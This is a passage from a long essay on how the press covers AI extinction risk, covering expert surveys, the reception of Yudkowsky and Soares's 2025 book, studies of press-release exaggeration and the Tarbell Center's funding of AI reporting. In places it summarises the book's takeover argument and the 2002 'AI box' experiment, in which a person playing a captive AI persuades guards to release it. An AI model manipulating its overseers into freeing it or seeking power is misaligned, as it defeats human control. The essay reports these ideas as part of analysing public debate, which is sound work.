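Surveys can partly measure how divided the experts are. AI Impacts, the research group for which Katja Grace runs her surveys, has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. For the newest round, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It collected answers in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the main figures. Researchers were asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe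 loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 round's median as 5 percent and its mean as 16.2. One headline could therefore use the median to say that researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled, while another used the mean to say that it had risen by about two points, and both would be correct. People tend to answer such questions in round figures, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. In the 2023 round, 38 percent of respondents, the figure quoted earlier, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a one-in-ten chance. With other wordings of the question, that share was as high as 51 percent, according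 to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, so the new figure is at the top of the old range.

Reporters have struggled to describe these numbers accurately. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that a survey of leading scientists put a 5 percent chance on AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. This presented the median of many guesses as a joint finding and left out that some respondents had been thinking of a world in which humans survive but lose power. Gizmodo did quote the researchers' warning that such predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey itself and drew attention to effective altruism's growing focus on AI as an existential threat.

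In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace uses the 2023 round to answer the suspicion that worried people are more likely to fill in a survey about AI. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of those who answered a first question reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. She also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5 percent.

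This is a good answer to the charge that enthusiasts produced the result, but it gives less reason to trust the result as a forecast, because some of those people said they couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject. Grace herself calls the figures rough estimates, and thinks they matter chiefly because they refute the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. The response rate has also fallen, from 15 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in the newest round, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

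A survey from University College London seems to contradict this. It asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and the answers were sorted by hand. Ananya Karanam, who coded most of them, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3 percent named existential risk, and calls the result a corrective to media hype. But the most common answer, malicious use, drew only 11 percent, so existential risk was named about a third as often. Another 4 percent named the control of AI or its alignment with human values, which many people would count as part of the same concern. Grace's *FAQ* puts the survey's response rate at 4 percent, though she has an interest in the comparison.

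The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a one-in-ten chance that AI ends in disaster and still write "deepfakes" when asked for a main worry. AI Impacts found a similar pattern within its own sample. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 percent of researchers called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

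Other recent figures concern different events, and a hurried reporter could easily mix them up:

- In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a panel polled in May and June 2026, the median expert gave 2 percent to an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, if AI progresses slowly. If it progresses rapidly the figure is 10 percent.
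- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance each of catastrophe by 2030. There a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, or merely 100 billion dollars in losses.
- The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least 10 percent to an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, while Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

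"Experts see a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe" could describe any of them, including the one where the catastrophe is a financial loss.

### Coverage in proportion

Researchers are split almost exactly in half on whether the risk reaches one in ten, so a story that gives equal space to both sides of that question is not false balance. But if a reporter quotes only Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die, and someone who calls the whole idea science fiction, the story leaves out the median researcher, who thinks disaster is unlikely but gives it a one-in-ten chance. Readers will reasonably suppose that experts are certain of either doom or safety.

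TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a November story from Washington State's public affairs broadcaster, roughly follows this pattern. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, represents those who are worried. He cites the AI Impacts survey as showing a median 10 percent chance "that this technology kills us all if we keep building it", but the question the researchers answered was broader than that. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, represents the other side. The story says he considers fears of a takeover overblown, but gives none of his reasons, and then quotes him on centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. The two men are therefore talking about different risks, and a reader can't tell which step of Scher's argument LeCun rejects.

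A proportionate account needn't be long. This invented paragraph would do:

In December 2024, about 1,500 AI researchers estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human power. Half of them put the chance at 10 percent or more. These estimates are guesses, since nobody knows how to calculate the odds. Only one in ten of the researchers invited took part.

The reporter could then spend the rest of the story on which step a worried researcher and an unworried one disagree about, and why. Some outlets already print parts of this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that "doom" means extinction to some people and something wider to others. The Czech technology site SMARTmania did more in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (September 2026),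 a story about filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. It quotes one who likens humanity's chances to a coin toss, then says that the twelve are not a representative sample and gives the AI Impacts figures and response rate for comparison.

That comparison matters because estimates vary so much depending on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* points out that the questions differed slightly and that the audience had chosen to come. A reporter looking for quotes there would easily have found people who were alarmed.

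It is harder to say how many stories extinction deserves. If editors followed researchers' everyday worries, most coverage of AI's dangers would be about misuse and false information. Mecklin has argued for putting existential subjects first, at least at the Bulletin, because the other issues won't matter without a civilisation. Surveys can't settle which rule is better, since the first depends on what worries people now and the second on how much there is to lose. The risk figures also don't show what researchers want done. In the newest AI Impacts survey, 34 percent favoured faster progress over the next five years and 34 percent favoured slower, so a reporter who cites the 10 percent median as support for a pause is claiming more than the researchers said.

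## The 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, and whether a strong case survives into print

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They had spent years making the same argument to people inside the AI industry, and they wrote the book for a general audience. They did not soften the claim for these readers, and Soares had already explained in public why he thought bluntness would help.

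### Soares's theory

About two and a half months before the book came out, Soares (2025) urged people who worry about AI to say what they believe "loudly and often" in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker. They learn that believing AI will kill everyone is shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to answer seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. He also thinks a softened case backfires, because people can often tell when a speaker is holding something back.

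Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that by his account more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction. They didn't, and the governor vetoed the bill. A friend who had helped write it concluded that Soares's advice was wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who called AI regulation a handicap in the race with China, and J.D. Vance, who called it a favour to big technology companies; neither was talking about extinction. Soares thinks anyone who did hear about extinction would have wondered why the proposed remedy was an annual report. He admits the episode fits his friend's theory as well as his own.

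Soares judges courage by what a person says, regardless of tone. If someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger tells a senator that terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons would be bad, Soares counts it as cowardice, even though the statement is true. He would rather hear "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death."

The evidence in the post comes from dinners and book endorsements. At one dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence could wipe everyone out, and that this might begin within three years. The guests had misjudged the official, but the story doesn't show that bluntness persuades people, because the official already held the view.

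The endorsements are more useful because Soares says something about who turned him down. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Most celebrities they emailed unexpectedly didn't reply, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. There is no proper count for these other groups, because the table the two men tried to keep of their requests "quickly devolved into chaos". People who dislike a book seldom write a blurb for it, so the praise would look warm even if opinion were divided. Blurbs also appear in the endorser's own words, without a reporter choosing which part to quote, so even a complete record of them couldn't predict how the press would treat the book.

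In his review of the book on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also noticed that MIRI and its more moderate rivals sincerely hold their positions, and that each side happens to believe its own position is better publicity. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and would respond to a clear one. Its rivals think caution keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments.

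### Doubts in the comments

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed, but he objected to treating a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it. Listeners may then wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots, and they lose the chance to say they don't find it obvious and ask why they should believe it. Shlegeris tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, presenting "AI is a huge deal" as simpler to believe than "the AI might want to take our stuff".

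Soares answered that he wasn't recommending condescension. He was worried about people who are sure the race to superintelligence is reckless but who, when an official asks how bad things look, start wondering aloud whether the risk is 25 percent or 90. Shlegeris replied that he knew nobody who lacked conviction in front of officials for that reason. Neither man could show the other the conversations he had in mind, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

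Shlegeris's advice seems better suited to interviews than Soares's. A reporter has to ask why the source believes the claim and then find someone who disputes it. If the source says which step of the argument is hardest to accept, the reporter can choose a critic who disputes that step.

Another commenter said the dinner story was evidence of which beliefs officials like to hear, not of how to voice them. The same exchange turned to whose vote a stronger SB 1047 would have won, given that the companies and investors who had lobbied against the mild version would hardly have supported a harsher one. On this view, Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares granted that his version of the bill might have been less likely to pass, though he thought it would have done more for public discussion. He doubted that better AI explained the whole change, since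 congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023.

One person who puts the risk nearer 25 percent objected that they can't honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly managed stop might make things worse, much as the Iranian leftists who wanted the Shah gone didn't get the revolution they had hoped for. Soares advises people to say what they believe, but most AI researchers who did so would be less quotable than he is. The median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey would have to say that disaster is unlikely but has a one-in-twenty chance. If reporters favor blunt statements, they will keep calling the people with the highest estimates.

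A reader also noticed that Soares's good examples all begin from "I", while in the bad ones the speaker presses the listener to agree ("we can all agree", "it's worth focusing on"). If the good ones do work better, this difference in grammar might be part of the reason.

The comment most relevant to publicity came from someone who had worked for about a year at PauseAI, a campaign group. The commenter had initially expected people who joined over copyright or jobs to become concerned about extinction later. The group got its material into a Facebook community of 80,000 artists who oppose AI-generated art, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also drew little attention. The commenter now thinks extinction should come first in everything the group does. This supports Soares, but the commenter mentions no equally intensive campaign about extinction for comparison, and the artists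 may simply have had their own organisations.

Almost all of this argument concerns conversations with officials, a bill, and recruitment. The book's publicity campaign put the theory in front of reporters.

### September 2025

The book's title states its conclusion, so every reviewer had to print it, and editors couldn't trim it as they can a quotation. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 was similarly hard to cut, and like the title it gives no reasons. The title also leaves out a condition. In the text, Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. Because their own title omits this condition, they have little ground to object that the magazine Arc did the same when it summarised the book as saying that if anyone anywhere builds smarter-than-human intelligence,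 everyone will die.

The New York Times published a profile of Yudkowsky four days before the book came out. Its headline, which the blogger Currier (2025) reproduced, was "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down". The Indian newspaper DT Next ran a lightly edited version, *DoomsdAI*, in which roughly 20 of the 47 paragraphs concern Yudkowsky's life, followers and manner. The article reports that he left school after eighth grade, wrote a Harry Potter novel longer than *War and Peace*, and swapped a golden top hat for a newsboy cap before his book tour. He had at first resisted a profile, arguing that rational people should care about ideas and not personalities.

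The article gives his reasons in three paragraphs. The first paragraph explains that an AI wouldn't automatically become friendlier as it became cleverer, which is part of the second of the five steps described earlier (builders don't reliably get the goals they intended). The next covers the third step, power-seeking, but defines it as the idea that an AI "could adopt strategies that end up harming humans". It doesn't state why an AI would do this, so readers have to work that out from an example about an AI that destroys humanity to make paper clips. The last paragraph describes a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The article doesn't explain the fourth step, how an AI would defeat the people trying to stop it, which is perhaps the step a newcomer is most likely to doubt.

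The reporter, Kevin Roose, raised the objections himself. He asked whether researchers' progress in understanding how AI models work internally had changed anything. Yudkowsky compared this to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. The comparison is memorable but only restates his confidence. Roose also asked about present harms, the benefits of AI, and the danger of violence by Yudkowsky's followers, and printed an answer to each. He then put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent and said he doesn't think controlling AI is a lost cause, without saying why.

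The profile contains the best evidence for Soares's theory in any of this coverage, and some evidence against it. Roose contrasts Yudkowsky and Soares with people who talk "mealy-mouthed pablum" about balancing benefits and risks, and suggests that the two deserve credit for stating their views openly. But he also reports that blunt talk has led some people to dismiss Yudkowsky as an extremist or a crank. Yudkowsky's candour earned Roose's respect, though Roose still thought he was wrong about the odds.

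On the same day, the news site Semafor published a much shorter piece that covered more of the argument. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, explained that companies grow these systems without understanding them, that the companies' methods of correcting them will at some point stop working, and that a powerful enough model will then pursue its own agenda. He also covered the fourth step, that no switch could turn the model off in such a networked world and that a model sealed in a vault would manipulate people into letting it out. He quoted Soares's reason for expecting the worst, that happy and healthy people "are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

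The headline got the book wrong. The words "too fast" imply that a slower pace would satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, but Albergotti's article says they don't offer building the technology more slowly as an option. Someone who read only the headline would have seen a softer argument than the book or the article makes.

Albergotti read the book "with an open mind" but was not convinced. He thought its scenario was possible but probably very unlikely, and complained that nobody could disprove it. He cited an opposing essay by an anonymous physicist, who expects advanced AI to be flawed, especially at tasks it wasn't built for, such as conquering the planet. That is a real objection to the fourth step of the argument. He also cited Margrethe Vestager, a former European commissioner, who thinks discrimination is a bigger threat than extinction. Her view doesn't refute any step of the argument.

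Semafor had to correct the piece. It had originally reported that 5 percent of AI researchers believe the technology will lead to extinction, when the survey had found that the median researcher gave extinction a 5 percent chance. The error made it seem that a few researchers were convinced and the large majority weren't worried, when the typical researcher was somewhat worried.

Reviewers differed over whether to discuss the author or the claim. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* began by admitting the temptation to reflect on the author, then said the only question that matters is whether the book is right. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* began by comparing AI to an arcane religion with priests and worshippers. The table adds these reviews to the two articles above but covers only the reviews' openings, which influence how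 readers take the rest.

| Piece | Headline | Steps of the argument | Space for personality | Who rebuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times profile, as DT Next printed it | "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down" (in the Times) | Steps 2, 3 and 5, and part of 1 | About two-fifths of the paragraphs | The reporter |
| Albergotti in Semafor | "Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast" | All five, with little on why an AI would seek power | Almost none | The reporter and an anonymous physicist |
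| The Argument, opening | "If someone builds it, will everyone die?" | Steps 1 and 5 | The reviewer sets it aside | Nobody yet |
| Las Vegas Review-Journal, opening | "Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat? These writers think so" | Step 5 | A few words | The reviewer, who finds some predictions less convincing than others |

The authors were equally blunt with everyone that month, so the kind of article each journalist was writing better explains why the articles differ. Roose was writing a profile, and his several meetings with Yudkowsky gave him more material about the person. Albergotti was writing about a book and had room for little except its argument.

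Reviewers could also criticize the book's tone without addressing its reasoning. Stephen Marche, reviewing it for the Times, compared it to spending time with "the most annoying students you met in college" while they tried mushrooms for the first time, and Albergotti repeated the line in Semafor. Praise could be just as vague. One favourable review that Currier quotes concluded that anyone interested in the future "has a duty to read what he and Soares have to say", which a reviewer could write without believing the book's argument.

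Several publications described Yudkowsky in religious terms. Roose called him a "doomsday preacher", and the Times headline called him a prophet. The Spectator called him "the leading prophet of AI doom", and Lawfare, a website on law and national security, repeated the Times's phrase in its review of the book. This is framing in Entman's sense, because it suggests how to judge the claim before the reader has heard the reasons. Calling him a prophet implies that his followers believe him on faith, and "faith" was also Metz's word for the forecast he disliked.

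Personal detail doesn't always crowd out the argument, though. The Spectator opened with an experiment from 2002, in which Yudkowsky played a captive AI in a text chat and tried to talk a guard into releasing it. At least two guards let it out, even though they knew the "AI" was dangerous and had nothing to offer them. The story introduces Yudkowsky and gives readers a reason to doubt that people could keep a clever machine locked up.

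Journalists kept the numbers more often than the doubts attached to them. At their first meeting, Yudkowsky told Roose that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill him, and Roose opened his profile with that line. By their last conversations, Yudkowsky was refusing to give such figures and telling people to "stop making up these numbers". Arc reported his odds of doom as 99.5 percent.

### Longer interviews

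In a long interview, the source can correct a summary before anyone publishes it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host, Spencer Greenberg, restated the argument and asked Soares whether he had the gist. Soares said he did, but wanted less emphasis on machines that "might kill us" and more on machines that don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, so that people die as a side effect. Greenberg then raised an objection many listeners would have had, asking why it isn't reassuring that ChatGPT and its rivals mostly try to help. Soares began his answer with an analogy to human evolution.

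Most short articles have no room for an exchange like that. In the Times profile, Roose mentioned that hundreds of millions of people use AI with no clear signs of impending doom, but he never raised the question of why helpful chatbots aren't reassuring. The drawback of a long interview is that its audience has usually chosen to spend an hour on the subject.

NPR tried to serve both audiences. Kaste (2025) reported on the tensions in Silicon Valley over AI safety and pointed listeners to a longer special episode with the arguments for and against AI doom. NPR also offered "the truly curious" a reading list that included a short version of the book's case from the Atlantic and a rebuttal from the same magazine. A listener who followed all of it would be better informed than a reader of the Times profile, but someone who heard only the radio report would have had to look for the arguments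 elsewhere.

Soares had hoped that politicians, journalists and ordinary people might take extinction seriously by the end of 2025. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, introduced him by saying that, collectively, people had "just stopped talking about the end of the world". That is one programme's impression, and programmes tend to present a guest as the lone voice on a subject. Even a careful count of stories couldn't show whether a gentler book would have done better, because Yudkowsky and Soares didn't publish one to compare.

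### How often sources say the story got it wrong

Researchers have studied how news stories relate to their sources for decades, but the measurements closest to this question come from local news and from health and science reporting. Some studies send people the articles that quote them and ask what is wrong. Scott Maier, a reporter turned academic, ran the largest such study in the United States. He sent 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers to a main source in each and got 3,287 back, a 68 percent response rate. The American Journalism Review dates the research to 2002 and 2003, and Maier published it in 2005. According to Stray's essay on news accuracy, sources found an error of some kind in 61 percent of stories and a plain factual error in 48 percent.

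*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) breaks down the American figures. Sources said that 21 percent of stories misquoted them and that the reporter had distorted their quotes in 21 percent, though the two groups may overlap. They also said that 15 percent of headlines were wrong, 18 percent of stories were sensationalised and 11 percent understated the matter. The most common complaint, at 28 percent, was that something essential was missing.

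These figures are relevant to the dispute over whether to talk to reporters. About one story in five contained a misquotation, which is some evidence against the pseudonymous reporter's view that sources exaggerate the danger. But sources rated the misquotations at 3 on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), and only 3 percent of them said they would be reluctant to help the newspaper again. The people most inclined to refuse all interviews seem to expect worse than what usually happens.

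Sources aren't neutral judges of stories about themselves. When asked what caused the errors, they most often blamed the reporter's lack of understanding, and they blamed wrong information from a source in fewer than 1 percent of the faulty stories. Experts made up about 12 percent of the American sources, so the study mostly reflects the views of officials, politicians and business people who talked to local papers.

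Hans Peter Peters and colleagues surveyed 1,354 researchers in epidemiology and stem-cell science about their contact with the media, and *Science* published the results in 2008. The researchers worked in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. Each had published at least twice in the field between 2002 and 2004, according to *Study* (2008), a release from Forschungszentrum Jülich, the institute that led the work. CORDIS's *Scientists' contacts with media mostly positive, survey reveals* reports that 57 percent were mostly pleased with their latest experience of the media and 6 percent were mostly dissatisfied. Still, 90 percent cited the risk of being misquoted as a concern.

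Far more of the scientists were afraid than dissatisfied, as the reporter who defends interviews would predict. Steve Miller, who co-wrote the survey, said he had often heard researchers tell stories about someone else's bad experience with the press. A scientist can be pleased with an article that contains mistakes, so the 57 percent doesn't contradict Maier's error rates. Devitt (2008), in *Scientists see bright side of working with media*, also reports the researchers' warning that the results might differ in more socially controversial fields, such as climate science. AI risk is such a field, and a critic of the AI companies is in a different position from an epidemiologist explaining a new result.

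These surveys can show that sources often think stories get things wrong. But none of them varied what the source had said, so they can't help a source choose between a blunt answer and a careful one.

### Whether the source's wording carries through

Researchers can study how a source's claims change in print by comparing its press releases with the newspaper stories that follow. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) gathered 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the scientific paper did. For example, a paper might report that people who drink more wine have higher rates of a cancer, while the release might say that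 wine causes the cancer.

A third of the releases that dealt with such correlations exaggerated them in this way. When a release did so, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it didn't. The odds of exaggerated news were therefore roughly 20 times as high when the release exaggerated. The pattern was similar for releases that gave readers health advice the paper hadn't given (58 percent compared with 17) and for those that applied animal results to people (86 percent compared with 10). Much of the hype that scientists blame on reporters was already in press releases that scientists had approved.

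Exaggeration made little difference to whether a press release got coverage. Among the releases about correlations, 57 percent of the exaggerated ones and 50 percent of the others led to at least one story, a gap small enough to be chance.

This is a correlation, as Sumner and colleagues acknowledge. Some findings may tempt both the press officer and the reporter to exaggerate, so the two would match even if the reporter never read the release. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the work with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The link held for causal claims (82 percent against 16) and for animal research (72 against 9), but disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect this was because of how they defined exaggerated advice. If a study linked chocolate to better health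 and a reporter sensibly added that nobody should overdo it, the coding rules counted that as exaggeration. They also cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so it's unsettled whether exaggeration helps a release get covered.

Only an experiment can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the finding. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran one with nine British press offices. The offices sent in 312 releases before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of four groups. In the first group, they suggested rewording the headline and main claims to match the evidence, so that "causes" became "may cause" where the study had found only a correlation. In the second, they suggested adding a sentence saying whether the study could show cause and effect. They suggested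 both changes in the third group and only a trivial one in the fourth, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could accept or reject any suggestion. Two coders who didn't know which group a release belonged to then read 2,257 news stories.

The randomised comparison found small effects:

| Outcome in the news | Change suggested | No such change | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | Yes |
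| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | No |
| Story said whether the study could show cause | 15% | 10% | No |
| Release with matched claims got any coverage | 55% | 55% | No |

These numbers probably understate what wording can do, because the trial's groups were treated too similarly for it to detect much. Many press offices had become more careful on their own, and some rejected the researchers' suggestions. In the groups where the researchers had suggested rewording, 91 percent of main claims matched the evidence, compared with 82 percent in the others.

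Adams and colleagues therefore also compared the releases by their final wording, regardless of the group they had started in. News headlines matched the evidence 60 percent of the time when the release's headline did, and 32 percent when it didn't. An explicit caveat appeared in 20 percent of stories when the release contained one and in fewer than 1 percent when it didn't. These differences are much larger, but this comparison isn't randomised. Careful press offices may deal with careful reporters, in which case the differences could be due to the reporters rather than the wording of the releases.

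The caveat figures are the most useful for someone with a complicated argument. Even on the favourable reading, four in five stories dropped the caveat, but reporters almost never added one unprompted. A source who wants the public to know which step is least certain therefore probably has to write it down, though most stories are still likely to omit it.

### What applies to the argument about extinction

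In the trial by Adams and colleagues, careful releases got as much coverage as the others. These releases hedged a claim without dropping it, as in the statement that wine "may" cause cancer. A researcher who says AI "may" kill everyone likewise hedges the claim without softening the case. Soares objects mainly to researchers who change the subject, for example by talking about misinformation instead. The trial didn't test that, so its result offers some reassurance only about hedging.

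Reporters also probably preserve wording better from a written text than from an interview. They can copy a sentence from a press release, but they have to pick a few lines from an hour-long interview, much of which answers their own questions. None of these studies compares the two directly. If this guess is right, the book's title, the 2023 statement and Yudkowsky's essay for TIME were more likely to reach readers intact than anything he told Roose over several meetings.

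Reporters repeat even a ready-made phrase only if it suits them. Penguin, the British publisher of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says in its description of the book that superintelligence would be "a global suicide bomb", but neither Roose nor Albergotti used the phrase. They had read the book or questioned its authors, and had opinions of their own, whereas health reporters often depend on a university's press release to make sense of a paper they have no time to study.

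The trial's method could be applied to AI. An organisation that publishes many reports on AI could write two versions of each press release, one that names extinction and gives the reasons and one that leads with milder harms, and randomly choose which one to send to reporters. Coders could then count how many steps of the argument appear in the resulting stories. The two versions would have to differ far more than they did in the health trial, and half of the releases would have to leave out what their writers most want to say. Most AI safety groups are also unlikely to issue 312 releases, even over several years.

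## The Tarbell Center: who pays for reporting on AI

A newspaper is more likely to explain the existential-risk argument well if it employs someone with time to learn it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit in San Francisco, pays reporters to cover AI at outlets that might otherwise have no specialist. Nearly all of its money comes from donors who worry about advanced AI, and critics say those donors are buying the coverage they want.

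### Fellowships, grants and donors

Tarbell's best-known programme is a one-year fellowship. According to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then work as newsroom reporters for nine, sometimes with an extra year. Salaries run from $75,000 to $135,000, depending on experience and city. Tarbell gives applicants a work test and an interview before any newsroom interviews them, so editors choose among people Tarbell has already approved.

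Past hosts of Tarbell fellows include CBS News, MIT Technology Review, TIME and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* also lists Bloomberg, the Guardian, NBC News and the Verge, and reports that the programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

Tarbell also gives reporters grants for single stories, and in October 2026 it announced larger grants for whole teams and shows. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that it aims to give out at least $10 million of these larger grants by the end of 2027. The first two were $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for "Machine Gods", a show NPR is making with Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, the reporter who profiled Yudkowsky. Tarbell's priorities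 include investigations of leading AI companies and their lobbying, explainers, AI in China and AI's effect on jobs, but not extinction by name.

In *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Tani (2026) described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement", and its grant records support that description. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supplied 89 percent of it. The foundation mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Another 8 percent came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz signed the extinction statement of May 2023, and he and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter,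 gave $150,000.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists smaller donors, including ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander.

According to the Washington Examiner, Tarbell says on its website that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". The newsrooms that receive the new grants also keep control of all editorial decisions. In his article on the grants, Roush promises autonomy for "our grantees", so he seems to have copied that passage from Tarbell's announcement, much as health reporters copy from press releases.

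Stories that Tarbell pays for end with a line naming the center. Transformer, the center's own online publication, discloses more. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the main funder and says that funders have no part in editorial choices.

### Too few specialists

Early in 2025, a new Tarbell employee defended the idea in *The Case for Journalism on AI*, written in a personal capacity. The piece cites an estimate by Shakeel Hashim, a Tarbell colleague, that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time, not counting Tarbell's fellows. The employee argued that outlets that depend on clicks have little reason to pay for in-depth reporting, and that working journalists can rarely take time off to learn a technical subject.

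The post doesn't explain how Hashim arrived at 20, and the number is surely out of date. In a staff memo that TIME (2026) published in August, the magazine's editors named five reporters who would be covering AI and technology by November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in late 2025 that he wasn't sure the field needed more fellowships, because he never had trouble finding enough to read.

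A low estimate also strengthens the critics' case. If only 20 other people covered AI full-time in 2025, that year's 16 fellows made up more than two-fifths of the world's specialists, and one organisation had screened all 16 fellows.

The employee also complained about the quality of coverage. A commenter objected that the post treated scepticism about rapid progress as a failure of journalism. The employee conceded that sceptical coverage was legitimate, but still thought most articles either embraced the companies' claims or dismissed everything, "with relatively few spotlighting the strongest version of arguments on both sides". Another commenter agreed, and added that an article arguing for one extreme view could be excellent if the writer gave reasons. This commenter disliked articles that rewrote press releases or expressed distaste for Silicon Valley instead of giving reasons.

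These are impressions rather than counts, but they fit some of the coverage of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which writers commented on Yudkowsky's manner before discussing his reasons.

A little testimony suggests that fellows do better than other journalists. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has dealt with several of them. In a comment that Manifund reproduces, he says they had read the paper before calling, asked critical questions, and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he meets, despite having less experience. He was explaining why he recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell. He also works in AI safety, so he may judge the fellows more favourably than a source who thinks the subject is overblown.

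### The power to choose

The fullest version of the objection comes from Dossier, a hostile and openly partisan newsletter. Jordan Schachtel's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, published there in June 2026, calls Tarbell an influence operation for a "left-wing tech billionaire". Schachtel says Tarbell pays an average of $7,600 per funded article, with some grants as high as $20,000. He argues that the center exercises editorial power before the reporter starts writing, because a panel scores the pitches and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. He doesn't claim that anyone tells reporters what to write.

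He is right about that much. A promise not to interfere with stories can't undo the effect of choosing who writes them. Suppose a newspaper can afford one new reporter and most needs someone to cover housing. If Tarbell offers it a free reporter to cover AI, the paper will print more about AI that year, whatever the reporter thinks. Tarbell would have influenced what the paper covers, even if none of the stories were slanted. NBC News took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, according to the Washington Examiner.

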